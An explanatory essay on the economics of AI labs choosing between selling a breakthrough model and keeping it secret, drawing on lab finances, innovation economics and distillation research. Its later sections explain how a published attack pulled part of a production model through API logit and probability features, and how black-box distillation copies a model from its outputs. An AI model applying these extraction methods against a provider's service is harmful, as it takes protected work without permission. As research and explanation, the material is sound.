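# Can an AI company profit from a breakthrough and keep it secret?

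## Why do selling a breakthrough and hiding it conflict?

An AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training sets the values of a model's weights, an enormous collection of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training and running models takes billions of dollars' worth of computing power, or compute, which labs pay for with investors' money and by selling access to their models. But competitors can also examine a model that is on sale, so a lab that makes a large advance has to choose between exposing it by selling it and giving up the income by keeping it secret.

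Suppose a lab finds a new training method that produces models much better at AI research than earlier ones. They propose experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results. Customers would pay a great deal for such a model, and the revenue would buy the compute the lab needs to get the most from its discovery. But once the lab launches the model, every rival learns that such a model is possible. Rivals can also buy access, collect the model's answers and train their own models on them. Because this model can do AI research, they can also use it to develop their next models. If the lab keeps the model in-house, only its own research speeds up, but it has to find the money for compute elsewhere.

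*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why a lab might keep a breakthrough to itself. A lab's own researchers are its scarcest and most valuable labour, so automating their work could become worth far more than selling licences, and withholding its best model also stops competitors from using it. The report was about the near future, and some of what it described is already happening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering and concluded that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A month later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both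 companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that people there are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Those sources were worried about safety, and none told Mills that either lab was holding a model back to stop rivals from copying it.

### How a lab earns money

Individuals and companies pay subscriptions for apps such as ChatGPT. Software developers pay to use an API, which lets their programs send requests to a model that stays on the lab's computers. The lab bills them by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Labs also sell products built on their models, such as coding assistants. The sums have grown quickly. Anthropic's prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic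 files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

Inference is the running of a trained model. Customers' requests and internal use, meaning the lab's use of a model for its own work, both require inference, so they compete for the same machines. (Stix and colleagues use "internal deployment" more narrowly, for a system that only its developer can use.) A lab normally has a model before the public does. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. The internal-public gap is the difference, in months or in capability, between the best model a lab has and the best one it sells.

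### What a sale gives away

A lab with a breakthrough might want to hide that the capability exists, how strong it is, how the lab produced it, or what the model's weights are. Some of these can become public while others stay secret.

A launch immediately reveals that the capability exists. This helps rivals because much research effort goes into ideas that fail, and a rival who knows that a goal is reachable can spend on it with more confidence. A lab can also reveal this without selling anything. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The model's existence is now public, though nobody outside Anthropic can buy it.

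A model's strength becomes known more slowly. Test scores give a first estimate, but a model that does well on one test may do poorly on another, and scores are a poor guide to usefulness in real work, as Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj point out in *Old Moats for New Models*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Customers learn the rest by using the model. If it is good at AI research, the customers best able to judge it are rival labs.

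A lab can sell access to a model and still hide how it made the model for a good while. Developers who paid for access to GPT-4 learned little about its internals. The method leaks in other ways, mostly through people who change jobs. Developers can also get around the need for the method through distillation, in which they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another and usually stronger model, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's ability even if its developer never learns how the original lab made the teacher. If the student gains most of that ability, keeping the method secret protects the lab very little.

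A lab can sell access to a model through an API without handing over its weights, the numbers that produce the model's text. The customer receives the text, and the weights stay on the lab's computers. Weights get out through theft, leaks or deliberate release, and a lab has to guard against theft even if it sells nothing.

The conflict between selling a breakthrough and hiding it is a matter of degree. The lab in the example could sell access through an API while keeping its weights and much of its recipe secret. But selling would put at risk its lead, the time a rival would need to reach the lab's present capability. The sale is a mistake if it shortens the lead by more than the revenue can lengthen it.

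### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the general problem before there was an AI industry. His 1962 paper, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treats invention as the production of information and explains why information is hard to sell. A buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. If a sale goes through anyway, any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Legal protection helps only partly, because using information productively is, Arrow wrote, "bound to reveal it, at least in part", and employees carry it from firm to firm.

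One of Arrow's examples closely fits the AI case. Suppose elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Another inventor who hears of this and starts testing chemically related metals is already using the discovery, and only an unimaginably subtle patent law could make that inventor pay for it. A rival lab that sees a model do AI research well and moves its own experiments in that direction is using the discovery in the same way.

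*Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* (Leppälä, 2013) argues that buyers are less ignorant than Arrow supposed. They can often tell in advance whether information would be relevant to them, but they doubt whether the seller can get it and will disclose it reliably. This seems right for AI, since nobody needs a demonstration to see that an automated AI researcher would be valuable. But it doesn't much help a lab that wants to raise money on a model it refuses to show, because investors will doubt whether the lab has it.

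An API avoids most of the paradox. The lab sells answers and keeps the information that generates them, so a customer can try the model and find out what it is worth, but still has to pay next month to keep using it. A lab that tried to license its training method to another lab would face the full paradox, because the other lab would want to see the method first. An API still doesn't avoid the problem in Arrow's remark about use. Each answer passes on a little of the model's ability, and distillation uses many answers to train another model to reproduce it.

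Arrow also considered owners who use their information themselves instead of selling it. He argued that without legal protection this is the only effective monopoly, but that it is wasteful for society and may not even benefit the owner much, since others might be able to exploit the information better. This is a serious objection for most inventions. For example, having a model that is brilliant at designing drugs does not give a lab the rest of a drug company. AI research is the exception because it is what labs already do. It is the capability a lab has most reason to hide, and the lab that made the advance is about as well placed as anyone to exploit it alone.

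### Who profits from an innovation

Arrow wanted to know whether markets produce enough invention. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece asked who profits from a successful innovation. Often it is not the innovator. The British firm EMI developed the CAT scanner, which Teece ranks as the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business to later entrants.

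Part of the explanation is what Teece called the appropriability regime, which is how far the nature of a technology and the law let an innovator capture the profits. The regime is tight for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for planning problems that anyone can program from a textbook. Tacit knowledge, which people can demonstrate but have not written down, is harder to copy than codified knowledge. Patents protect less than their reputation suggests, because competitors can invent around many of them cheaply. Trade secrecy can replace patents only if the firm can put its product before the public and still keep the underlying technology hidden.

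Teece's petrochemical example shows how a firm can meet that condition. Companies that license a refining or chemical process often need a special catalyst to run it. Analysing the catalyst reveals little about how it was made, and a licensee who breaks the contract can lose the supply. An API works in a similar way. The customer gets the benefit but stays dependent on the supplier and cannot work out the method from the product. The analogy fails on the most important point, because a competitor can roughly copy a model by training another on its outputs, a technique called distillation, while nobody can make a new catalyst by collecting what the old one produced.

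The rest of Teece's explanation concerns complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to profit from an innovation, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service. Some are generic and available to anybody, while others are specialised, like the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine. An innovator whose technology is hard to copy has time to build or buy these assets, but if copying is easy, the profits tend to go to whoever already controls them. Timing also matters, because until an industry settles on a standard design, an imitator can improve on the innovator's version and see its own become the standard.

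Three decades after the original paper, Teece (2018) argued in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* that protection is often weak for digital businesses and weaker still for technologies that many industries build on, including AI. The pioneers of such technologies typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value. But the AI Teece had in mind was often open-source software, free for anyone to use, and the leading labs have since become far more secretive about their methods.

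In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues applied Teece's framework to AI and found patents of little use. Google researchers had already described the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, in a freely available paper in 2017. Much machine-learning research may also be too abstract to patent, and patent offices work more slowly than the field moves. Secrecy offers better protection. Training a large model takes a feel for settings and data that textbooks seldom teach. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with early genetic engineering, which for years spread only as fast as its pioneers could train apprentices. Labs can also keep their weights and training data secret. The economists concluded that AI breakthroughs are well protected from imitation for now, but warned that engineers who change employers will weaken that protection.

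They do not expect secrecy to keep newcomers out in the long run. They still expect a few large firms to dominate, through six complementary assets: compute, the capacity to serve models to users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback. Their test case is Llama, a model whose weights Meta offered to researchers on application in early 2023. About a week later, a copy was on the internet forum 4chan. By the end of the year, 30% of new language models from startups and academic groups were derived from Llama, but customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The episode is good evidence of what happens when weights get out, but poor evidence about API sales, because a company that sells access through an API keeps the weights to itself.

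Azoulay and colleagues wrote their list of assets with competition policy in mind, but some of those assets would be worth less to a lab that hid its best model. Compute, the asset AI research needs most, would keep its value because it is as useful for internal research as for serving customers. The capacity to serve millions of users would be worth little without the users. The lab would also get no user feedback on the new model, although the economists thought it too early to say how large an advantage such feedback gives. The lab would still have to pay for its compute, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

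### What depends on the answer

Labs have needed customers, so they have put new capabilities on the market. This has had the useful side effect of letting governments, scientists and competitors try them out. A lab that could cover its costs without selling its best model would have no commercial reason to keep giving outsiders that access.

Stix and colleagues argue that automated research favours whoever is already ahead. A lab that went from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions could pull away from its competitors and, before anyone outside noticed, gather enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions. This is a scenario, and they acknowledge having little public information about what labs do internally. It also assumes that more researchers would mean much faster progress, but limited compute might hold them back. Still, it could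 happen without a conspiracy if a lab earned more by staying quiet than by selling. Outsiders would then depend on disclosure laws or on leaks like those that reached Mills.

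## How much does a lab depend on selling its best model?

Anthropic has lately received far more money from investors than from customers. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of the year, and the company raised another $117.6 billion when it went public in November. That much money could keep a lab running for some time without sales of its best model. But investors were funding a company whose sales were growing very fast, so a lab that stops selling risks losing investment as well as revenue.

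### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Labs usually quote a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent month or so scaled up to a year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same disclosure, adds that it rose by $10 billion that month. When a company grows this quickly, its run rate is well above its recorded revenue. Anthropic recorded revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second.

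The clearest available split of this money is by customer. About 80% comes from businesses and developers, according to 虎嗅网's *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026), a Chinese analysis of competition between labs. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and about 250 had brought in at least $10 million. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes three product lines: a platform for developers to build their own software, the coding agent Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Business users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month each on average, which suggests programmers and companies' own software account for most of the income.

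OpenAI is now smaller than Anthropic by this measure, though the companies may calculate it differently. Its run rate passed $40 billion in August, about double the figure at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). People familiar with the company attributed the growth to coding tools, subscriptions and a young advertising business, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026). OpenAI has many more casual users than Anthropic, and only about 59 million of its 900 million weekly users in early 2026 paid. Advertising income depends on how many people use ChatGPT, and most of them probably don't need the strongest model. Programmers are more likely to notice when a competitor's model is better.

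Both companies have turned to the stock market. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering brought the company $91.6 billion before fees, and that seven technology companies bought a further $26.0 billion of shares privately. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* that OpenAI filed confidentially in June for its own listing, which Parekh expects in 2027.

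### What the money pays for

Most of the money goes on compute. By November Anthropic had made $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and the infrastructure around it. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic has to pay much of this even if it leaves the machines idle. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% by value of seven large contracts worth $630 billion.

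At its October run rate, Anthropic would earn enough in a year to pay the first $70.7 billion of its commitments, but would have little left for salaries and other expenses. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year, so Anthropic can pay its suppliers only if sales keep growing or investors keep putting in money. Its profits are too small to make up the difference. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice.

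OpenAI is further from covering its costs. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). 虎嗅网 reports that the company's internal forecasts show it using about $218 billion of cash from 2026 to 2029 before its cash flow turns positive in 2030. The record funding round in March would cover a little over half of that.

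A lab divides its compute between serving customers and research, which includes experiments, training new models and internal use. Labs seldom publish the split, but their accounts put limits on it. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Those 48 cents paid for both research and serving customers, so serving customers must have cost less than 48 cents per dollar of revenue. If it cost 30 cents, which is only a guess, customers used about five-eighths of Anthropic's compute and research used the rest.

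Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research in 2024 and $2 billion on inference. In 2025 OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving users, was 33%. On revenue of $13 billion, that puts the cost of serving users at about $8.7 billion, or a quarter of the company's total spending. The rest included salaries and marketing, so research compute made up less than three quarters of the total.

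A lab that withholds its best model can therefore do research on the machines that would have served the new customers. It has already paid for those machines, so this partly offsets the lost sales.

### How much revenue needs the newest model?

Customers of an older model might keep paying for it or leave as soon as a rival offers something better. Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit on how much revenue is at stake. Revenue grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, so that growth made up 72% of third-quarter revenue. If none of it would have happened without new models, then 72% of revenue depended on them. The true share must be lower, because some customers would have spent more on the old models as they found new uses for them.

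Prices are the best evidence that a lead brings in money only while it lasts. In June 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the performance of OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut o3's API price by 80%. Leads like this are short. On LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one, the top position changed hands 21 times in 39 months, and no model held it for more than five months. LMArena is a rough guide, since a difference that voters can detect may not matter to a company whose software already works. But if a lab sold nothing new for six months, several rivals would probably pass its best public model.

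Price wars can end. In May 2024 Chinese companies cut their API prices by as much as 97% within about two weeks, and Baidu made its main models free. By August 2025 more than 70% of the 17 suppliers in one survey were raising prices again. When the Chinese lab Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it charged the same as Anthropic's standard price for Claude Sonnet. A lab whose model has been matched loses the premium for being ahead, but it can still charge for use of the model.

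New models also make work cheaper for customers. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If Anthropic had kept Opus 5.5 to itself, its customers would have kept paying about two thirds more per task than they would with the new model, and a rival with a similar improvement could easily have undercut the company.

It is harder to judge how quickly customers leave. 虎嗅网 argues that businesses rarely switch once they have built a model into their work, because replacing the whole setup costs more than a cheaper supplier would save. It cites a remark by Anthropic's finance chief that customers who paid $100 last year now pay $500 on average. This is good evidence that customers stay with Anthropic, but little evidence of whether they would stay with an old model, because Anthropic kept giving them new ones.

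The third quarter of 2026 was closer to a real test. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality: users disliked three successive versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue had grown about two and a half times in the previous quarter, and now it grew by a little under half. Some of the slowdown may have been seasonal, and growth had to slow at some point. But if Mowshowitz is right about the cause, weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth considerably without driving away large numbers of existing customers. In that case, a lab that withholds its best model for a few months loses mostly new business. Its existing business is in danger mainly if a rival catches up with the models it still sells.

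### Six months without the best model

In this example, a lab starts with Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion. If it launches its new model, its run rate rises steadily by $10 billion a month, as Anthropic's did in October, and reaches $141 billion after six months. The run rate averages $111 billion over that period, so the lab brings in $55.5 billion in revenue. If it withholds the model, it launches nothing else either, and the outcome depends on what its customers and rivals do.

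| If the lab withholds the model | Revenue over six months | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers keep buying more of the old models, and the run rate rises by $5 billion a month | $48.0 billion | $7.5 billion (14%) |
| The run rate stays at $81 billion | $40.5 billion | $15.0 billion (27%) |
| The run rate stays at $81 billion for three months; then a rival catches up, the lab cuts prices by 80% on half its sales, and usage does not rise | $32.4 billion | $23.1 billion (42%) |

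The middle case seems the best guess, and it would mean about a quarter of the next half-year's revenue depends on the newest model. The third case is harsh, because customers normally use more of a model when its price falls. But a breakthrough might sell much faster than the models behind October's growth. If it added $20 billion a month instead of $10 billion, the loss in the middle case would double to $30 billion, provided the lab had enough machines to serve the extra demand.

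Anthropic could afford the middle case. The missing $15 billion is about an eighth of what Anthropic raised in November, and the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It would also get back compute worth up to about $7 billion, at the second quarter's ratio of 48 cents to the dollar. OpenAI would find the same decision harder because its plans already assume years of losses.

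The lab continues to lose sales after the six months end. Its annual run rate is then $60 billion lower than it would have been, so it brings in $5 billion less each month until the late launch catches up. Investors who value a company by its growth would see no growth for half a year. A lab that needs to raise money during that time is in a much worse position than one that raised it just before.

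### Labs that need sales less

Google DeepMind, the lab behind Gemini, belongs to Alphabet, which made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, largely from advertising. That is more than Anthropic raised in its record offering, and Alphabet earns it every year without needing investors. Alphabet also makes money when other labs succeed. Parekh lists Anthropic's commitments as including about $161 billion for five-year leases on Google's AI chips, arranged through the chip company Broadcom, and about $115 billion for Google's cloud business. Google could keep its best model off the market and still take a share of what Anthropic earns.

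Google sells Gemini widely. It has a search business to defend against chatbots, and its cloud customers expect good models. So a lab that can afford to withhold its best model may still have strong reasons to sell it. But if Google did withhold a breakthrough, it could do so for years, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI would have to keep raising money from investors.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) avoided depending on sales by not selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 to build superintelligence without releasing products first. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion. In an interview that November with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that larger labs' advantage in research funding is smaller than it seems, because they spend so much of their money on inference and product staff.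 He also said that SSI's plan might change. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had a product, and was selling one by October.

Investors will fund a research plan and a famous scientist, as they did with SSI, but they have not given SSI nearly enough to compete on compute. Its $3 billion would cover about two weeks of Anthropic's commitments for the coming year. At the scale of the leading labs, investors have wanted to see revenue, customer numbers and falling costs, and Anthropic's prospectus gave many such figures.

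Some investors look mainly at what a lab might build next. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund Situational Awareness has a stake in Anthropic, told his own investors in a letter of 24 November that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 and that most of today's companies will lose their value along the way. The letter leaked, and *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) describes the fund's bet on Anthropic. Someone with these beliefs might gladly fund a lab that stopped selling to reach superintelligence sooner. But Aschenbrenner gains if others come to share his view, and relying on such backers is risky. His fund nearly collapsed in July, when bets on AI shares that it had made with borrowed money went wrong.

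Once investors have put money into a lab, they may have little power to make it sell its best model until it needs more funding. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share. The company's legal form also requires it to weigh a public mission against shareholders' financial interests.

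A lab with a secret breakthrough and disappointing sales would then have to show investors the model. It could let a few of them test it under a confidentiality agreement, without revealing the weights or the training method. This would answer the doubt Leppälä describes about whether the seller has what it claims. A few investors might provide enough money, since only seven companies supplied the $26 billion in Anthropic's private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. But Google and Microsoft develop competing models, and the other five supply the chip industry that every rival lab depends on. Several of the investors most able to replace the income from customers are therefore among those the lab would most want to keep the breakthrough from.

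## What does a rival learn when a model goes on sale?

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records what a customer could learn about the model on 23 October 2026, the day Moonshot began selling it. The model cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A version that ran two to three times faster cost twice as much. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored the model at 55, three points below Opus 5.5. Willison also asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and saved both the drawing and the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

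A rival lab could have done the same and then sent millions more requests. This posed little risk to Moonshot because it planned to publish the weights twelve days later. A lab that wants to protect a breakthrough has to consider how much of this information its customers can see and how a competitor could use each part.

### Knowing that it can be done

A competitor's launch can make a risky project worth funding. Suppose the project costs $1 billion and would be worth $5 billion if it succeeded. At a 10% chance of success, the expected return is $500 million, so a sensible lab turns it down. If a competitor's launch raises the chance to 60%, the expected return is $3 billion, and the lab starts work without seeing any of the competitor's code.

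Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares a model going on sale to the first four-minute mile, which Roger Bannister ran in 1954. John Landy ran another less than seven weeks later. The paper's example from science is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, working from limited public information.

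OpenAI's o1 is the best case to study among language models. OpenAI found that a model becomes much better at mathematics and programming if it writes out long reasoning before it answers. It trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards successful attempts. Buck and Anders estimate in *How useful is the information you get* that OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months. They have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method.

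OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It hid the raw reasoning traces from customers and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. But in the announcement it named reinforcement learning as the method and published charts showing that scores rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. Rivals therefore knew which method to try and what results they could expect.

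The Chinese lab DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for the full version of o1. R1 was weaker elsewhere. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran several reasoning benchmarks and found a gap of 12.1 points. DeepSeek closed the gap with an update in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

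DeepSeek's researchers developed much of R1 themselves. They started from the lab's own model, DeepSeek-V3, and used a training method called GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. In GRPO, the model generates a group of answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers first tried this without any worked examples of reasoning, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 they added a few thousand examples of clear reasoning before further rounds of reinforcement learning. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but the rise to 71.0% came from training on the DeepSeek model's own answers.

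DeepSeek probably learned from o1's launch which of its own ideas to back. Nobody publicly matched o1 during the ten months it was secret, and DeepSeek came close with R1 within four months of o1 going on sale. But DeepSeek already had its training method, and Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more compute when they answer. R1 would probably still have come without the launch, though it might have come later.

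### Scores, price and speed

Test scores show where a new model is strong, which hints at how the lab trained it. If a model is much better than its predecessor at mathematics and programming but no better at writing, the lab probably trained it on problems whose answers a program can check. Scores can also mislead, partly because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public tests. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their own set of benchmarks. A lab can publish scores without selling the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos about a month after it began using the model internally.

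Price and speed are clues to a model's size. The price sets an upper limit on the cost of producing a token, provided the lab isn't selling at a loss. Speed is a clue because a computer has to read the weights a model uses each time it produces a token. A chip that reads 8 trillion bytes a second can read 100 billion one-byte weights at most 80 times a second. From the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models, Epoch AI guesses that they have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Such guesses are rough, because a lab can speed up a model by spreading it over more chips or serving fewer customers at once. Moonshot, for example, sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at two speeds, so speed alone doesn't reveal its size.

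A rival that knows the size of a model can estimate how much compute it would need to build something similar. That helps with planning, but it doesn't bring the rival any closer to having the model's abilities.

### Outputs and reasoning traces

Outputs reveal much more, because a rival can train on them. They also include far more than finished answers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists tool use, error corrections and feedback on proposed solutions among the outputs a copier can collect. From a model that does AI research, a rival would get plans for experiments, working code and interpretations of results.

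A reasoning trace gives the steps between a question and its answer. If a word problem asks how many seats on a plane will stay empty, a student model learns little from the answer "24" alone, but the trace shows which numbers to multiply and which to subtract. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hide full traces from customers or replace them with summaries.

Summaries of a model's reasoning still help a rival copy it. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, student models improved when trained on summaries, though less than when trained on full traces. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers that a lab shows, then used the reconstructions to train a student.

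### Token probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000, and turns the scores into probabilities. The customer normally sees only the token the model picks. Some APIs have also returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which developers use to judge how certain an answer is.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that a language model's token scores can reveal part of the model itself. The model condenses the text so far into a list of internal numbers, whose length, called the hidden width, might be 2,048. The last layer of weights converts this list into 100,000 token scores. Since all the scores come from the same 2,048 numbers, they can vary in only 2,048 independent ways (the score lists lie in a 2,048-dimensional space), however many prompts a customer sends.

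The attack uses this fact to measure the width. The attacker sends more prompts than the largest plausible width, stacks the resulting score lists into a table and calculates how many of them are independent. That number stops growing when it reaches the hidden width. The APIs returned only the top few scores, but they let customers raise the score of a chosen token, so the attackers pushed one token after another into the top few and worked out the original scores.

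Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One remedy the researchers had proposed was to stop customers from adjusting scores and reading probabilities in the same request.

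One layer is a small part of a model, not enough to run GPT-3.5 Turbo. Token probabilities are more valuable to a rival as training material, because they contain far more information than the text alone.

### How distillation works

A developer who can read a teacher's token probabilities can train a student to match them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), using models that recognise images and speech. With language models, teacher and student read the same text, and each gives a probability for every possible next token. The developer measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer, and repeats this over a large amount of text. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

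L = T² · Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is a setting called the temperature. Both models divide their scores by T before converting them into probabilities, so a T above 1 gives unlikely tokens more weight. The factor T² keeps the size of the adjustments steady when T changes. If T is 1, the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then L is about 0.085. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. (Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from this only by an amount the student cannot affect, and they added a second term for the correct answers.)

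The probabilities a model gives to unlikely answers are very informative. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that an image model may give a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far tinier chance of being a carrot, and a student can learn from the difference which things look alike. In one test, they removed every 3 from the handwritten digits they used to train a student. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had learned about them only from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

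Without probabilities, a developer can still train on the teacher's text. The developer sends prompts, saves the answers and trains the student to give each token of those answers a higher probability. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, uses the standard loss for this, the negative log-likelihood. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is:

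L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term is small when the student assigns a high probability to the teacher's next token. The developer adds up the losses for all the saved answers and adjusts the student to reduce the total. In the three-token example, the student would learn which token the teacher picked, but nothing about the chances of the other two. Sampling many answers to the same prompt recovers some of that information, but the developer has to pay for the extra answers.

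Training on text has another weakness. The student practises on the teacher's sentences but later has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never have made, it is in a situation that its training didn't cover. A developer can avoid this by letting the student write its own attempts and having the teacher grade them, a method called on-policy distillation. For each token y that the student writes, the grade is:

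log p(y) − log q(y)

If the student gave the token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the grade is about +1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.01, the grade is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. On average this reduces the reverse KL divergence, so the student learns to avoid text the teacher would be unlikely to produce.

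An ordinary API fully supports only training on text. Matching probabilities requires the teacher's complete list of probabilities for every token, and grading requires its probabilities for text that the student wrote. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that APIs for the leading models typically return neither. But copiers can approximate grading. They can ask the teacher to mark each attempt in words, which takes a great many requests. Or they can save the teacher's answers once and train a critic, a separate model that learns to tell those answers from the student's. The critic's scores then serve as the student's reward.

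### How much passes to the student

Allouah and colleagues tested what a small model can learn from commercial ones. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta with about 3 billion weights, on solutions written by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, which is much harder. The table shows the share of test problems that the Llama model solved.

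| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's solutions | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's solutions | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's solutions | 54.8% | 14.8% |

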